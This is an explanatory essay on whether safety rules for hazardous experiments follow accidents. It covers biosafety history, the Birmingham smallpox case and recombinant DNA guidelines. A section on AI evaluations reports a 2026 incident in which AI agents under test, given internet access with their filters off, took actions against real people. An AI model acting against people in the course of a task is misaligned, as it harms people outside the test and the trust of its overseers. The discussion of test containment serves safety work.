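# Why safety protocols for hazardous experiments tend to follow accidents

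## What hazard review is, and what it would mean for rules to come first

Hazard review is a judgement, made before an experiment starts, of what could go wrong, how bad it could be, and whether the work may go ahead and on what conditions. Geneticists adopted it early for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Rose Hadshar, who surveyed biosafety standards for the research group Arb Research in 2023, recounts how scientists paused the new work themselves, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and recommended a gradual start with review of the risks. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their advice into guidelines in 1976. No accident prompted these steps. At Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, one of the physicists' rules followed a fatal accident. In May 1946 a screwdriver slipped while Louis Slotin was using it to hold two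 halves of a metal shell apart around a plutonium core. The radiation killed him nine days later, and the laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand.

When people say that safety rules follow accidents, they have cases like Los Alamos in mind, and these may well be the more common kind. But the saying covers several different failures, and the cases that come to mind first are not a representative sample, so it needs to be separated into distinct claims before anyone can test it.

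### A rule, a review and a review body

A safety rule covers a whole class of work in advance. For example, a rule might forbid anyone to enter an accelerator tunnel while the beam is on. A hazard review examines one proposed experiment. A review body is a standing group assigned to do such reviews, whether or not it can forbid the work. A laboratory can have any one of these without the others.

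American particle accelerators have rules and reviews, but not necessarily a committee. *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), an order that the US Department of Energy (DOE) approved in August for machines at its sites, is a rule that requires reviews. Before a machine first runs, the contractor in charge must write an assessment that identifies the hazards and describes the risk with and without controls. The assessment supports the machine's "safety envelope", the limits and safeguards it must operate within, which a DOE official must approve. If a credible accident could expose people at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation (roughly one abdominal CT scan) even with mitigation, a more senior official makes the decision. A readiness review then checks that the equipment, staff and procedures are fit for the work. Electron microscopes and other small machines are exempt from these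 requirements.

Biology relies on committees to review hazardous experiments. Under the NIH guidelines, a local institutional biosafety committee reviews experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and scrutiny rises with the danger. Middle Tennessee State University, or MTSU (2026), describes the strictest requirements for its researchers. Anyone who wants to give a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally needs approval from both the local committee and the director of NIH. Work with genes for a toxin that is lethal to vertebrates at under 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or seven millionths of a gram for a 70 kg animal, needs approval from the committee and an NIH office. An older chart from Nova Southeastern University shows the less strict levels, where experiments need only the committee's approval, need only notification, or are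 exempt. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, describes an Independent Third-Party Review Board, a new national body that is to oversee the most dangerous kind of research in addition to these committees.

Some bodies can only advise. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised NIH, which made the decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, takes a similar position towards the companies that build them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI staff offer their expertise and say they do not want to mandate requirements.

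Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to halt an experiment or refuse its restart, and its extent can vary even within one organisation. If an accelerator exceeds the limits of its safety envelope, the contractor must end the activity at once. A DOE official must approve the restart after a shutdown that DOE ordered, but for an ordinary start under an approved envelope, the contractor need only inform that official. Individual workers can hold stop authority too. Berkeley Lab gives all personnel the right and responsibility to stop work, without fear of retaliation. Under Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority*, any DOE employee may stop work that presents an imminent danger, but only the contracting officer may stop it for other reasons. Stop authority helps only if someone sees the danger in time to act, so hazards that unfold faster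 than a person can react have to be assessed before the experiment starts.

### Three ways for a rule to follow an accident

An incident is an unplanned event in which people lose control of an experiment, whether or not harm follows. It is an accident if it causes injury, death or damage, and a near miss if it could have caused serious harm but did not. If a new rule appears a year after an accident, at least three histories could have led to that sequence.

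Perhaps no rule existed. After a 2010 explosion in a university chemistry laboratory, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that research institutions' guidelines were typically lacking on potentially explosive materials. Federal workplace guidelines did not specifically address the hazard either. The board asked the American Chemical Society for guidance, and a task force of chemists wrote it, as *American Chemical Society issues guidelines for safer research laboratories* (2013) reported.

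A rule may already have existed without anyone enforcing it. The US laboratory standard, *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* (2011), comes from OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety, and applies to every employer whose staff use hazardous chemicals in a laboratory. The standard took effect on 1 May 1990, according to EHSO's *The OSHA Lab Standard*. Employers must identify any operation they believe is hazardous enough to need approval before work begins, as the trade magazine Lab Manager explains. If an employer never does this, no review takes place even though the rule exists.

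Whether the 2010 explosion involved a missing rule or a neglected one depends on how specific a rule has to be to count. A requirement for prior approval had been in force for almost twenty years and might have covered the experiment, since Lab Manager's example of work needing such approval is a potentially explosive chemical. But the investigators could still point out that federal guidelines did not specifically deal with explosives.

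Or people may have made the check and missed the hazard. In July 2026 AI models that AISI was testing took actions against real people over the internet. Staff had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk, but they wrote in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) that they "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. The accelerator order has a procedure for keeping reviews up to date. A contractor who plans a change that brings in a new hazard must have it evaluated first. If the contractor discovers a hazard that the approved envelope does not adequately cover, the affected work must stop immediately.

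An accident supports the claim that rules come late only if no rule covered the hazard beforehand. If a rule existed but was not enforced, the remedy is inspection and penalties, and if a review missed the hazard, the remedy is to repeat the review whenever the work changes. Counting all three cases as "rules follow accidents" makes the pattern appear nearly everywhere.

### Five dates

To compare one field with another, it helps to look for the same five dates in each:

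- when specialists first knew of the hazard
- when somebody first warned that this work needed precautions
- the triggering event, meaning the event that the rule's authors gave as their reason for writing it
- when the rule took effect
- when a review body began work

The gaps between the dates matter more than the dates. If the warning came before the triggering event, ignorance cannot explain the delay. If a rule appeared within months of the event after decades of warnings, the delay was probably not because the rule was hard to write.

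The event that triggers new rules need not be an accident. A former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and Congress responded in 1996 with a law on transfers of dangerous agents. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and stricter laws on possessing such agents followed within about a year. Both histories come from a US government account that Hadshar quotes. No accident is recorded for recombinant DNA.

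The dates also apply to particular hazards rather than a whole field, so a history of "biosafety" that gave a single date for the rule would hide the differences between hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* sets out a plan to extend the 1976 guidelines to all biohazards and to strengthen the local committees. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the draft came out on 19 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. The guidelines have covered gene splicing for fifty years but do not yet cover dangerous microbes that nobody has engineered, although other guidance does.

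### Why the pattern is easy to overstate

Accidents leave records such as investigations, lawsuits and the names of the dead. When a committee sends an experiment back for changes, the decision gets a line in the minutes, and nobody can say what would have happened without the changes.

To see how far this can mislead, suppose there are a hundred lines of dangerous research. Fifty have hazard review from the start, and one of those has a serious accident. The other fifty have no review, and ten of those have a serious accident. A historian who starts from the accidents will find that ten of the eleven had no review beforehand, although half of all the lines of research had it from the start. If review made no difference, and ten in each half had an accident, the historian would find the cases evenly split. So the more accidents review prevents, the rarer it looks in the accident record.

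The obvious remedy is to start from kinds of research instead of accidents, and to include kinds that had no accidents. But an empty accident record is hard to interpret, because it fits both a review that prevented harm and a hazard that was small to begin with. Recombinant DNA had review from the beginning and the feared disasters did not come, but Hadshar notes that the work turned out not to be particularly risky and that NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines. A biorisk expert also told Hadshar that there is often no good evidence that a particular standard reduces risk. Cases of early review can therefore show that people can act before an accident, but they are much weaker evidence that acting early prevented harm.

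A rule can follow an accident without being caused by it. In a field where something goes wrong every year or two, every new rule will follow an accident, whatever prompted it. An event can also hasten a rule that was coming anyway. McLeish (2017), one of the scholars Hadshar quotes, thinks the main legacy of the SARS epidemic was the urgency it gave to finalising an update of the International Health Regulations, the agreement under which states report outbreaks. If the update needed finalising, some version of it already existed.

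Historians can also disagree about what drove the same laws. Hadshar quotes Johnson and Casagrande (2016), who found that the literature and speakers at regional symposia named SARS, and the laboratory infections that came with it, as the main motive for new legislation and safer laboratories. They include China among the countries that drew lessons. Qiu and Hu (2021), also in Hadshar's notes, attribute China's biosecurity legislation largely to the country's joining international conventions. Both accounts may be right about different laws. A timeline that lists a Chinese statute right after SARS would not show whether SARS prompted it. The 1996 law on transfers is a better case because the government's account gives the event as the reason and the law's contents address it.

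### How a test of an AI system can be a hazardous experiment

An AI evaluator is an organisation or team that tests whether AI systems can do harmful things, such as break into computers or help make a weapon. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Some evaluators work inside the companies that build the systems, some in government and some independently. Developers increasingly rely on the results to decide whether a system is safe to release.

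Much of this work poses little danger. The methods in AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* include having experts try to break a model's safeguards and studying how much more a bad actor could do with the model than with a search engine. In tests like these, the model mostly produces text, and a person has to act on it before anyone gets hurt.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. In a typical AISI cyber test, evaluators give the agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The agent then works on its own. It can run programs and, if the evaluators allow it, send data to the outside world.

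Evaluators have had a good reason to allow it. A test that restricts the model may miss a dangerous ability, and a developer may then release the system believing it is safe. To find the most a model could do in an attacker's hands, AISI's staff turned off the filters that normally block misuse and gave it internet access. These conditions make a test more informative but also more hazardous. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate in November 2026, lists much the same conditions as higher-risk: access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or weakened safeguards.

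Containment means the barriers and practices that keep a hazard inside an experiment. Microbiologists grade theirs in four biosafety levels, matched to the organism and the work. AI evaluators use a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from their other systems, but a sandbox with open internet access is deliberately left partly unsealed. The agents in AISI's July tests used access that staff had given them rather than breaking out, and AISI found no resulting harm, which makes the episode a near miss. The same month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an OpenAI test in which models had accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work.

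AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October. Agents no longer have internet access by default, and staff who want to give an agent access must now justify it.

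## Laboratory infections and the making of biosafety levels

The four American biosafety levels for work with microbes come from a manual published in 1984. By then, laboratory workers had been catching the diseases they studied for at least ninety years. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, dates the earliest case in the literature to 1893, when a researcher accidentally injected himself with tetanus bacteria. A German safety manual of 1919 already advised against eating in the laboratory and sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth.

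### Counting infections

Journals reported laboratory infections a few at a time, so nobody could tell how common they were. Meyer and Eddie (1941) collected 74 American laboratory cases of brucellosis, a fever that people usually catch from livestock. They called the handling of cultures "eminently dangerous to laboratory workers" and attributed some of the cases to carelessness or poor technique.

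Sulkin and Pike (1951) sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories and collected reports of 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal. Only a third of the cases had been published. Just 215 infections (16%) followed a known accident, which in these surveys means a mishap that somebody noticed, such as a spill or a needle prick. Mouth pipetting and syringes accounted for most of these 215.

Pike kept adding cases, and by 1976 the total was 3,921, with 164 deaths. Fewer than 20% followed a known accident. For most of the others, the only thing known was that the person had worked with the microbe.

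Accidents may also have caused some of the other 80%. In another survey, 92 of 102 laboratories kept no records of accidents and 73 kept no written records of infections, so an infection from a forgotten spill would have seemed "unexplained". Pike also could not calculate how risky the work was, because the surveys did not show how many people did it. Harrington and Shannon (1976) could make a comparison for one disease, tuberculosis, and found that medical laboratory workers in England had five times the general population's risk.

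Still, the low share mattered for anyone writing rules. Most infections had not followed a noticed mishap, so laboratories could not have prevented them by investigating each mishap and banning whatever caused it. Suspicion therefore fell on ordinary work that seemed to go well.

### What Fort Detrick measured and built

Camp Detrick in Maryland, later Fort Detrick, was a centre of the US Army's biological weapons programme. *Pandora's Gamble* (2023) reports more than 145 confirmed infections among its workers from 1943 to 1950. None is recorded as fatal, but many people spent days or weeks in hospital, and some never recovered fully. Arnold Wedum, a physician, directed safety there and was responsible for preventing such infections. Microbiologists at the time tended to honour their casualties. Invention & Technology's *Why There Hasn’t Been An Anthrax Outbreak* quotes Wedum speaking in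 November 1953 of "a well justified pride in our martyrs to public health research", which he began to qualify in his next sentence.

Wedum's group tested the suspicion about ordinary work by sampling the air. Reitman and Wedum described the method in *Microbiological Safety* in 1956. Staff placed samplers around a technician doing a routine task with a harmless, easily recognised microbe. Each sampler drew in a cubic foot of air a minute through 340 small holes, and any bacteria in the air landed on a plate of nutrient jelly. After a day or two the staff counted the colonies that had grown.

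Almost every task released an aerosol (fine airborne droplets or particles), and small changes in technique made large differences. Snapping open a glass tube of freeze-dried bacteria produced 86 colonies on average, but fewer than one if the technician wrapped the tip in alcohol-soaked cotton before breaking it. When a tube broke in a centrifuge, the average was 4 colonies if the liquid stayed in its holder and 1,183 if it splashed onto the side of the machine. Opening a high-speed blender right after use produced too many colonies to count. These figures are underestimates, because the samplers caught only 43% to 73% of the bacteria in trials with a known concentration.

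Wedum reported in *Laboratory Safety in Research With Infectious Aerosols* (1964) that inhaling about ten of the bacteria that cause tularemia or Q fever had sickened at least half of the volunteers in experiments. He also warned that an accident with a culture plate or a centrifuge could infect people one or more floors away.

The measurements made inhalation a likely explanation for the unexplained infections, without proving it in any particular case. Detrick investigated 90 illnesses from 1953 to 1957 and could not explain at least 65% of them. Wedum also reviewed 51 infections among people doing aerosol research and could assign a cause to 23. Seven of those 23 involved breaking a laboratory rule, for example by turning off a cabinet's ventilation, even though there was a full-time safety staff.

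The group protected technicians mainly with equipment. Technicians worked behind glass in ventilated cabinets that drew contaminated air away from them, or used gloves fixed into gas-tight cabinets. They spun tubes inside sealed cups and filled pipettes with rubber bulbs instead of their mouths. Reitman and Wedum thought filtering a whole building's air usually mattered much less, because the greatest danger to technicians lay within a foot of their noses.

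Wedum then ranked the work by risk and matched the ranks to equipment. Making dry powders of infectious microbes came near the top, followed by deliberately spraying them into the air. Ordinary laboratory studies of the same organisms ranked lower, and classroom demonstrations with killed specimens came last. The ranking depended on what people did with a microbe as well as on which microbe it was. ABSA's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* recounts that Wedum used four indicators to judge the danger, the first being the number of laboratory infections. The surveys' counts therefore directly informed the precautions for each rank.

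Military secrecy slowed the spread of this knowledge, but probably not by much. The Army kept *Safety Program at Camp Detrick 1944 to 1953* (Wedum, 1953) secret until 1979, and only the Army's three biological warfare laboratories attended the first Biological Safety Conference. Throughout the 1950s, though, the Camp Detrick group published its air measurements in open scientific journals.

### From lists of microbes to four levels

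In August 1967, workers at laboratories in Marburg, Frankfurt and Belgrade fell ill with a severe haemorrhagic fever after handling monkeys from Uganda or their tissues. The outbreak infected 31 people, including some who caught the disease from patients, and killed seven. The cause, now called Marburg virus, was previously unknown, so no list of dangerous microbes could have included it. A precaution could have helped only if it applied to the activity, such as cutting up fresh tissue from wild animals, regardless of what the tissue was thought to contain.

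American officials nevertheless began with a list of known microbes, which the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) sorted into classes by hazard in a booklet that had reached its fourth edition by 1974. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA added graded descriptions of laboratories in 1976. CDC and NIH drew on both for *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the 1984 manual. *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023) notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) had published its own manual a year earlier.

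Each level in the American manual combines working practices, safety equipment and features of the building:

| Level | Typical organisms | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that do not make healthy adults ill | Open bench, hand-washing, no mouth pipetting |
| 2 | Microbes of moderate danger, which mostly infect through cuts, needles or swallowing | Restricted access; a cabinet for tasks likely to create aerosols |
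| 3 | Microbes that can infect through the air and may kill | A cabinet for all open work; two sets of doors; air that flows inward |
| 4 | Microbes with a high risk of fatal disease, usually with no vaccine or treatment | Gas-tight cabinets or full-body suits with an air supply; a shower on the way out; an isolated zone |

To assign work to a biosafety level, a laboratory first considers how easily the microbe infects people, how ill it makes them, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. It then considers the hazards of the procedure, such as large volumes, sprays, needles or animals. The laboratory chooses a provisional level, consults a specialist from outside the team, and checks that the staff have the skills to work at that level. It should repeat the assessment when the work changes.

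In practice, people often choose a laboratory's biosafety level by looking up only the microbe. A draft of the fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* warns of the misconception that a microbe's risk group directly determines the level. The level also depends on the task. A hospital laboratory can test blood for HIV at level 2, but growing the virus in large, concentrated batches calls for level 3 precautions. Wedum's ranking had already distinguished the microbe from the task.

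The manual is guidance rather than law, although funders can require grant recipients to follow it. Hadshar pointed out in 2023 that a rich American could legally build a dangerous flu virus in a basement, as long as the purpose was peaceful.

Reitman and Wedum published their measurements in 1956, and Pike wrote in 1979 that the knowledge, techniques and equipment to prevent most laboratory infections already existed. The United States still had no single code covering the range of laboratory work, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why the manual came so late.

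It is harder to say how many infections the levels have prevented, but reported laboratory cases of Q fever have fallen. In 1940 the disease infected 15 of the 153 people in one NIH building within 54 days, according to *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research*, a 2025 review. Sulkin and Pike knew of 104 American laboratory cases before 1951. A catalogue of published laboratory infections from 2001 to 2021 contains no Q fever cases. Better containment is a plausible reason, but a change in the amount of Q fever research could also have contributed. Some infections may also be missing from the record, because laboratories in most places still have no duty to report them.

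### Smallpox in London and Birmingham

British officials acted much faster after smallpox escaped from a laboratory. In March 1973 an assistant at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught the disease at work and passed it to two hospital visitors, who both died. By 8 June the government's Chief Medical Officer had sent laboratories an interim safety code, drawn up by a committee of inquiry under Philip Cox. A working party under George Godber then wrote a stricter code and proposed a permanent review body, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group (DPAG), which first met in November 1975. Laboratories took part voluntarily, and DPAG advised the health department on whether each was fit to work with a particular organism and on what conditions.

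One of the laboratories it approved was at Birmingham University's medical school. On 11 August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked on the floor above, fell ill. Doctors diagnosed smallpox on 24 August, and she died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived. Henry Bedson, the professor who ran the laboratory, took his own life while Parker was ill. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) set out what a government inquiry had learned about the laboratory and DPAG's approval of it.

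DPAG's inspector had visited for half a day in February 1976. The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing room, all of which the Godber code called for, and no steriliser with doors on both sides of the barrier. The inspector recommended approval anyway. Bedson had an excellent reputation and was said to supervise a few named staff personally. The department vaccinated its own people diligently, and the region needed somewhere to diagnose suspected smallpox. DPAG agreed, noting that laboratories had long worked safely with smallpox in worse conditions. The code allowed this discretion, since Godber's working party had designed it for organisms such as Marburg virus and expected DPAG to adjust it for others.

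The inspector's picture of the work was badly incomplete:

- Nobody was using the smallpox room during the visit, although the laboratory's day book records considerable work there on the same day.
- The inspector did not learn that staff grew the virus in tissue cultures, and assumed that they did not need the centrifuge in the outer room. In fact they went in and out repeatedly during experiments.
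- Bedson was supposed to be supervising the work. A research student who had begun working with smallpox in 1975 told Shooter's team that Bedson never once supervised her handling of live virus. She was not among the people named to the inspector.
- Nobody mentioned an outbreak in 1966 that had infected 73 people. The first of them was probably a photographer who worked in the same studio that Parker later used.

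The 1966 outbreak was a missed warning. The head of the department was worried enough to ask two outside experts to check the laboratory, and they were satisfied, but the university held no formal inquiry. An American observer recorded at the time that nobody had checked whether the ventilation of the two floors was connected. Shooter thought the laboratory had probably infected the first photographer too, though this could no longer be proved.

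Conditions changed after the approval. DPAG had asked the laboratory to seek fresh clearance if its staff, facilities or programme changed significantly, but it relied on the laboratory to report such changes, and no one inspected again on its behalf. The staff estimated that smallpox work had tripled by March 1977. In May 1978 the laboratory received 22 more strains, and the pace rose again, perhaps tenfold, because the work had to end that December. Staff handled up to 90 culture dishes in a session. The safety cabinet was too small for that many, so they drew off the infected fluid on the open bench. They also carried virus to the outer room on the gowns and gloves they had worked in.

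Two other bodies had a chance to intervene. WHO, which helped to fund the research, told Bedson in April 1978 that "the expected benefit of your work far exceeds the minimal risk". Its inspectors visited the next month and reported "considerable reservations". They saw someone pipetting by mouth, which Bedson said involved a less dangerous pox virus and would not happen again. WHO agreed that the smallpox work could continue until the end of the year and did not tell the British government about its concerns. Bedson himself chaired the university's committee on dangerous microbes, which had not met since February 1977. He was also a member of DPAG. The reviewers therefore relied heavily on Bedson, who was overworked, for information about his own laboratory.

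Shooter's team blamed DPAG's wrong advice on the group's poor knowledge of the laboratory, failure to foresee that practices would change, and misuse of its discretion. The team also concluded that the virus would not have escaped if staff had followed the Cox code and their own department's rules. The review that should have caught these breaches involved only one brief inspection, in which the reviewers did not see the laboratory's normal work. Four of the team's six members belonged to DPAG, which makes their criticism of the group more credible, though it might also have inclined them to stress the laboratory's failings.

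### The dispute over how the virus reached Parker

The laboratory was almost certainly the source. Nobody had recorded a case of smallpox anywhere since October 1977, and the virus from Parker was indistinguishable from a strain the laboratory was using in late July. It is much less certain how the virus reached her.

Shooter's team favoured the explanation that the virus had travelled through a service duct, which ran from the outer laboratory to a room directly above where Parker made telephone calls several times a day. When investigators released a harmless tracer in the laboratory, some of it reached that room. Parker had also placed an unusually large number of orders on 25 July, a day when staff were handling the strain. But the team knew of no proven case in which smallpox from laboratory cultures had spread through the air, and some experts doubted that it could. Alternatively, a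 colleague who often visited the outer laboratory and consulted Parker in the last week of July might have carried the virus on hands or clothing.

The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, prosecuted the university. The university contested Shooter's account in court, and the magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university took the verdict to mean that it was in no way at fault and that much of Shooter's assessment was wrong. Patrick Jenkin, the minister who released the inquiry's findings in 1980, wrote that the route of infection "remained unexplained".

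Some of the lessons depend on how the virus reached Parker. If it travelled through the duct, sealing the panels might have saved her. If it came on someone's hands, a shower and a change of clothes would have been more useful. Vaccination could have protected her in either case. The Cox code recommended offering it to everyone in the building, and the university decided in 1973 to do so, but the policy lapsed. Parker had last been vaccinated in 1966. The 1976 inspection showed that the laboratory was not following this part of the code, but DPAG approved the laboratory anyway.

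### Did accidents cause the standards?

Hadshar found no evidence that a laboratory accident had directly caused any particular biosafety standard, although workers were falling ill and microbes were escaping before the standards existed. This fits the history of the American manual, which grew out of surveys and measurements. Its first edition appeared forty-three years after Meyer and Eddie's warning, and no single infection stands out as having triggered it.

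The London smallpox outbreak is a counterexample. The deaths led to the Cox inquiry, which produced a code within about three months and recommended the kind of expert group that became DPAG. Hadshar's survey took about 40 hours and concentrated on the United States, so it could easily have missed this case. The 2014 incidents at American government laboratories, which preceded a funding pause for some virus research, may be another exception. Some British safeguards of the period had other origins. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, for example, placed general duties on universities as employers and covered far more than smallpox.

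One likely reason for the difference in speed is that the two people who died in London had never worked with smallpox, a disease the public already feared. Thousands of laboratory workers had been infected without creating the same urgency, but their infections mostly stopped with them. CDC recorded 109 infections among its staff from 1947 to 1973 and knew of no spread to their families or neighbours.

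Parker's death led to further changes. Shooter's team wanted inspectors to use a detailed checklist, read laboratory records and interview the people who would do the work. It also called for annual reviews and a legal duty to notify the authorities before handling the most dangerous organisms. By July 1980 the government had acted on some of the recommendations and was consulting on others.

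## Recombinant DNA: review set up before any accident

The American rules for recombinant DNA grew out of an objection to a planned experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, intended to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA that could copy itself in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, then put the product into the bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in newborn hamsters, and some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and carry the virus's genes into people. Berg consulted colleagues and found that nobody could rule this out. The Stanford group joined the DNA in a test tube but did not put it into live bacteria.

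The little evidence available on SV40 was fairly reassuring. Early polio vaccines had contained the virus by accident, and Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, reported no indication that it had harmed any of the millions of people who received them. But a vaccine delivers a fixed dose, while a gut bacterium carrying viral genes might keep copying them for years, a possibility nobody had data on.

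### From a letter to a pause

By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had found a much easier way to splice genes into bacteria. Scientists discussed the method that summer at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, and a majority voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, wrote the letter, which *Science* published. They suggested a committee to study the problem and, if appropriate, recommend guidelines. One colleague welcomed the committee but complained to Singer that the letter made the work sound hazardous when nobody could know whether it was.

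The academy formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 its eleven members, who included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a second letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories could not force anyone to stop, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

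NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October 1974, before there were any rules for it to apply. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) traces the guidelines to the 1973 conference, where both the new technique and its possible dangers had become apparent. The trigger was therefore a scientific advance, and a review body was at work within two years of it.

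### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged that the technique had no practical use yet but predicted that it would have one. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few should wait. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, promoted disabling the bacteria so that any that escaped would die, an idea that became central to the rules.

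Turning this agreement into detailed rules took another sixteen months. The advisory committee produced a draft in July 1975, and most of those who wrote in to criticise it thought it too lax. A subcommittee rewrote it. In December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, then held a public hearing and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, NIH (1976) called them stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. For example, the Asilomar recommendations allowed scientists to put a part of SV40's DNA that did not cause cancer into *E. coli* with minimal containment, but the new rules required one of the two highest grades of laboratory.

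Under federal law, an agency is supposed to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. Fredrickson issued the guidelines before the impact statement, on the grounds that hazardous organisms were more likely to escape while there were no rules. In the statement, NIH wrote that the hazards were speculative and that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

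### How the review worked

The guidelines began by barring researchers from using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing microbes, cloning genes for highly potent toxins, or releasing altered organisms into the environment. Researchers also could not give a microbe a drug resistance it did not acquire naturally, if that might weaken a treatment.

Everything else needed two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four grades, P1 to P4, the forerunners of the biosafety levels. Biological containment had three grades for *E. coli*. EK1 meant using K-12, a long-used laboratory strain that does not usually settle in a healthy gut, to carry DNA that could not easily move to other bacteria. For EK2, researchers had to alter the bacteria or the carrier DNA so that at most one in a hundred million copies of a test gene survived outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system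 that had also passed tests in animals or people.

Making a bacterium this feeble took several attempts. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, removed K-12's ability to make an ingredient of its cell wall, so that it should have burst unless the laboratory supplied that ingredient. Some of the bacteria still survived a trip through a rat's gut by coating themselves in a protective slime. After Curtiss also deleted the genes for the slime, he found no survivors.

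The rules were strictest for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers chopped up all of an organism's DNA and inserted the pieces without knowing what each one did. The source of the DNA determined the containment:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
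| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to contain genes that would work in a human body, or viruses that could infect one. In January 1977 no EK3 system existed, so researchers could do primate shotgun experiments only in the country's few P4 laboratories. Containment could be lowered if researchers learned more about the DNA. Someone working with a bird gene, for instance, could lower either physical or biological containment by one grade after purifying the fragment to 99% and showing that it was free of harmful genes. The committee had deliberately set the initial levels high. Singer lists this among the guidelines' general principles, along with lowering the levels only on substantial evidence and reviewing the rules at least once a year.

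Review started with the scientist proposing the experiment, whose grant application had to estimate the hazard, propose containment and certify that suitable facilities and training existed. A local biohazard committee examined the laboratory and could demand stricter precautions. NIH's study sections, the panels that judge the scientific merit of applications, also checked the hazard estimate. Disagreements they could not settle went to the advisory committee or an NIH office. The advisory committee mainly revised the guidelines and assessed new bacterial strains. A 1978 revision gave the local committees, by then called institutional biosafety committees, much more of the reviewing and required at least a fifth of their members to come from outside the institution.

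NIH enforced the rules through its grants, which an institution could lose for breaking them. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding after he put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy in 1980 without approval from the university's review committee. The rules at first applied only to work that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but other federal agencies later imposed them on their own researchers. Congress debated several bills to cover private companies but passed none, so companies complied voluntarily.

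### Testing the feared risk

Some relevant tests were under way before the guidelines came out. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist, had given K-12 genes that help other strains cause diarrhoea. The altered bacteria colonised calves better but were no better at causing disease. Falkow and two colleagues still warned that K-12 could pass its genes to hardier bacteria in the gut.

The most direct test of whether bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal used polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH chose it because it infects mice very easily and leaves antibodies that reveal even a mild infection. The team spliced the virus's complete DNA into disabled *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. A second set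 of experiments, published alongside the first in 1979, used a virus that infects bacteria as the carrier. Injecting this carrier infected mice when it held two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

Rowe and Martin concluded that splicing the virus into bacteria made it many orders of magnitude less infectious. Critics pointed to the positive result and argued that one mouse virus could show little about other hazards, such as a gut bacterium that made a hormone. But specialists in gut infections agreed at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that K-12 could not become an epidemic germ. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, which made it much less likely that a random piece of animal DNA would yield a working protein in bacteria.

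NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages. The 1978 revision exempted some experiments and lowered containment for others. In 1980 most work with E. coli K-12 moved to the lowest containment level. By 1982 experiments that the original guidelines had banned could go ahead with special approval. That year the advisory committee considered making all the guidelines voluntary but decided against it.

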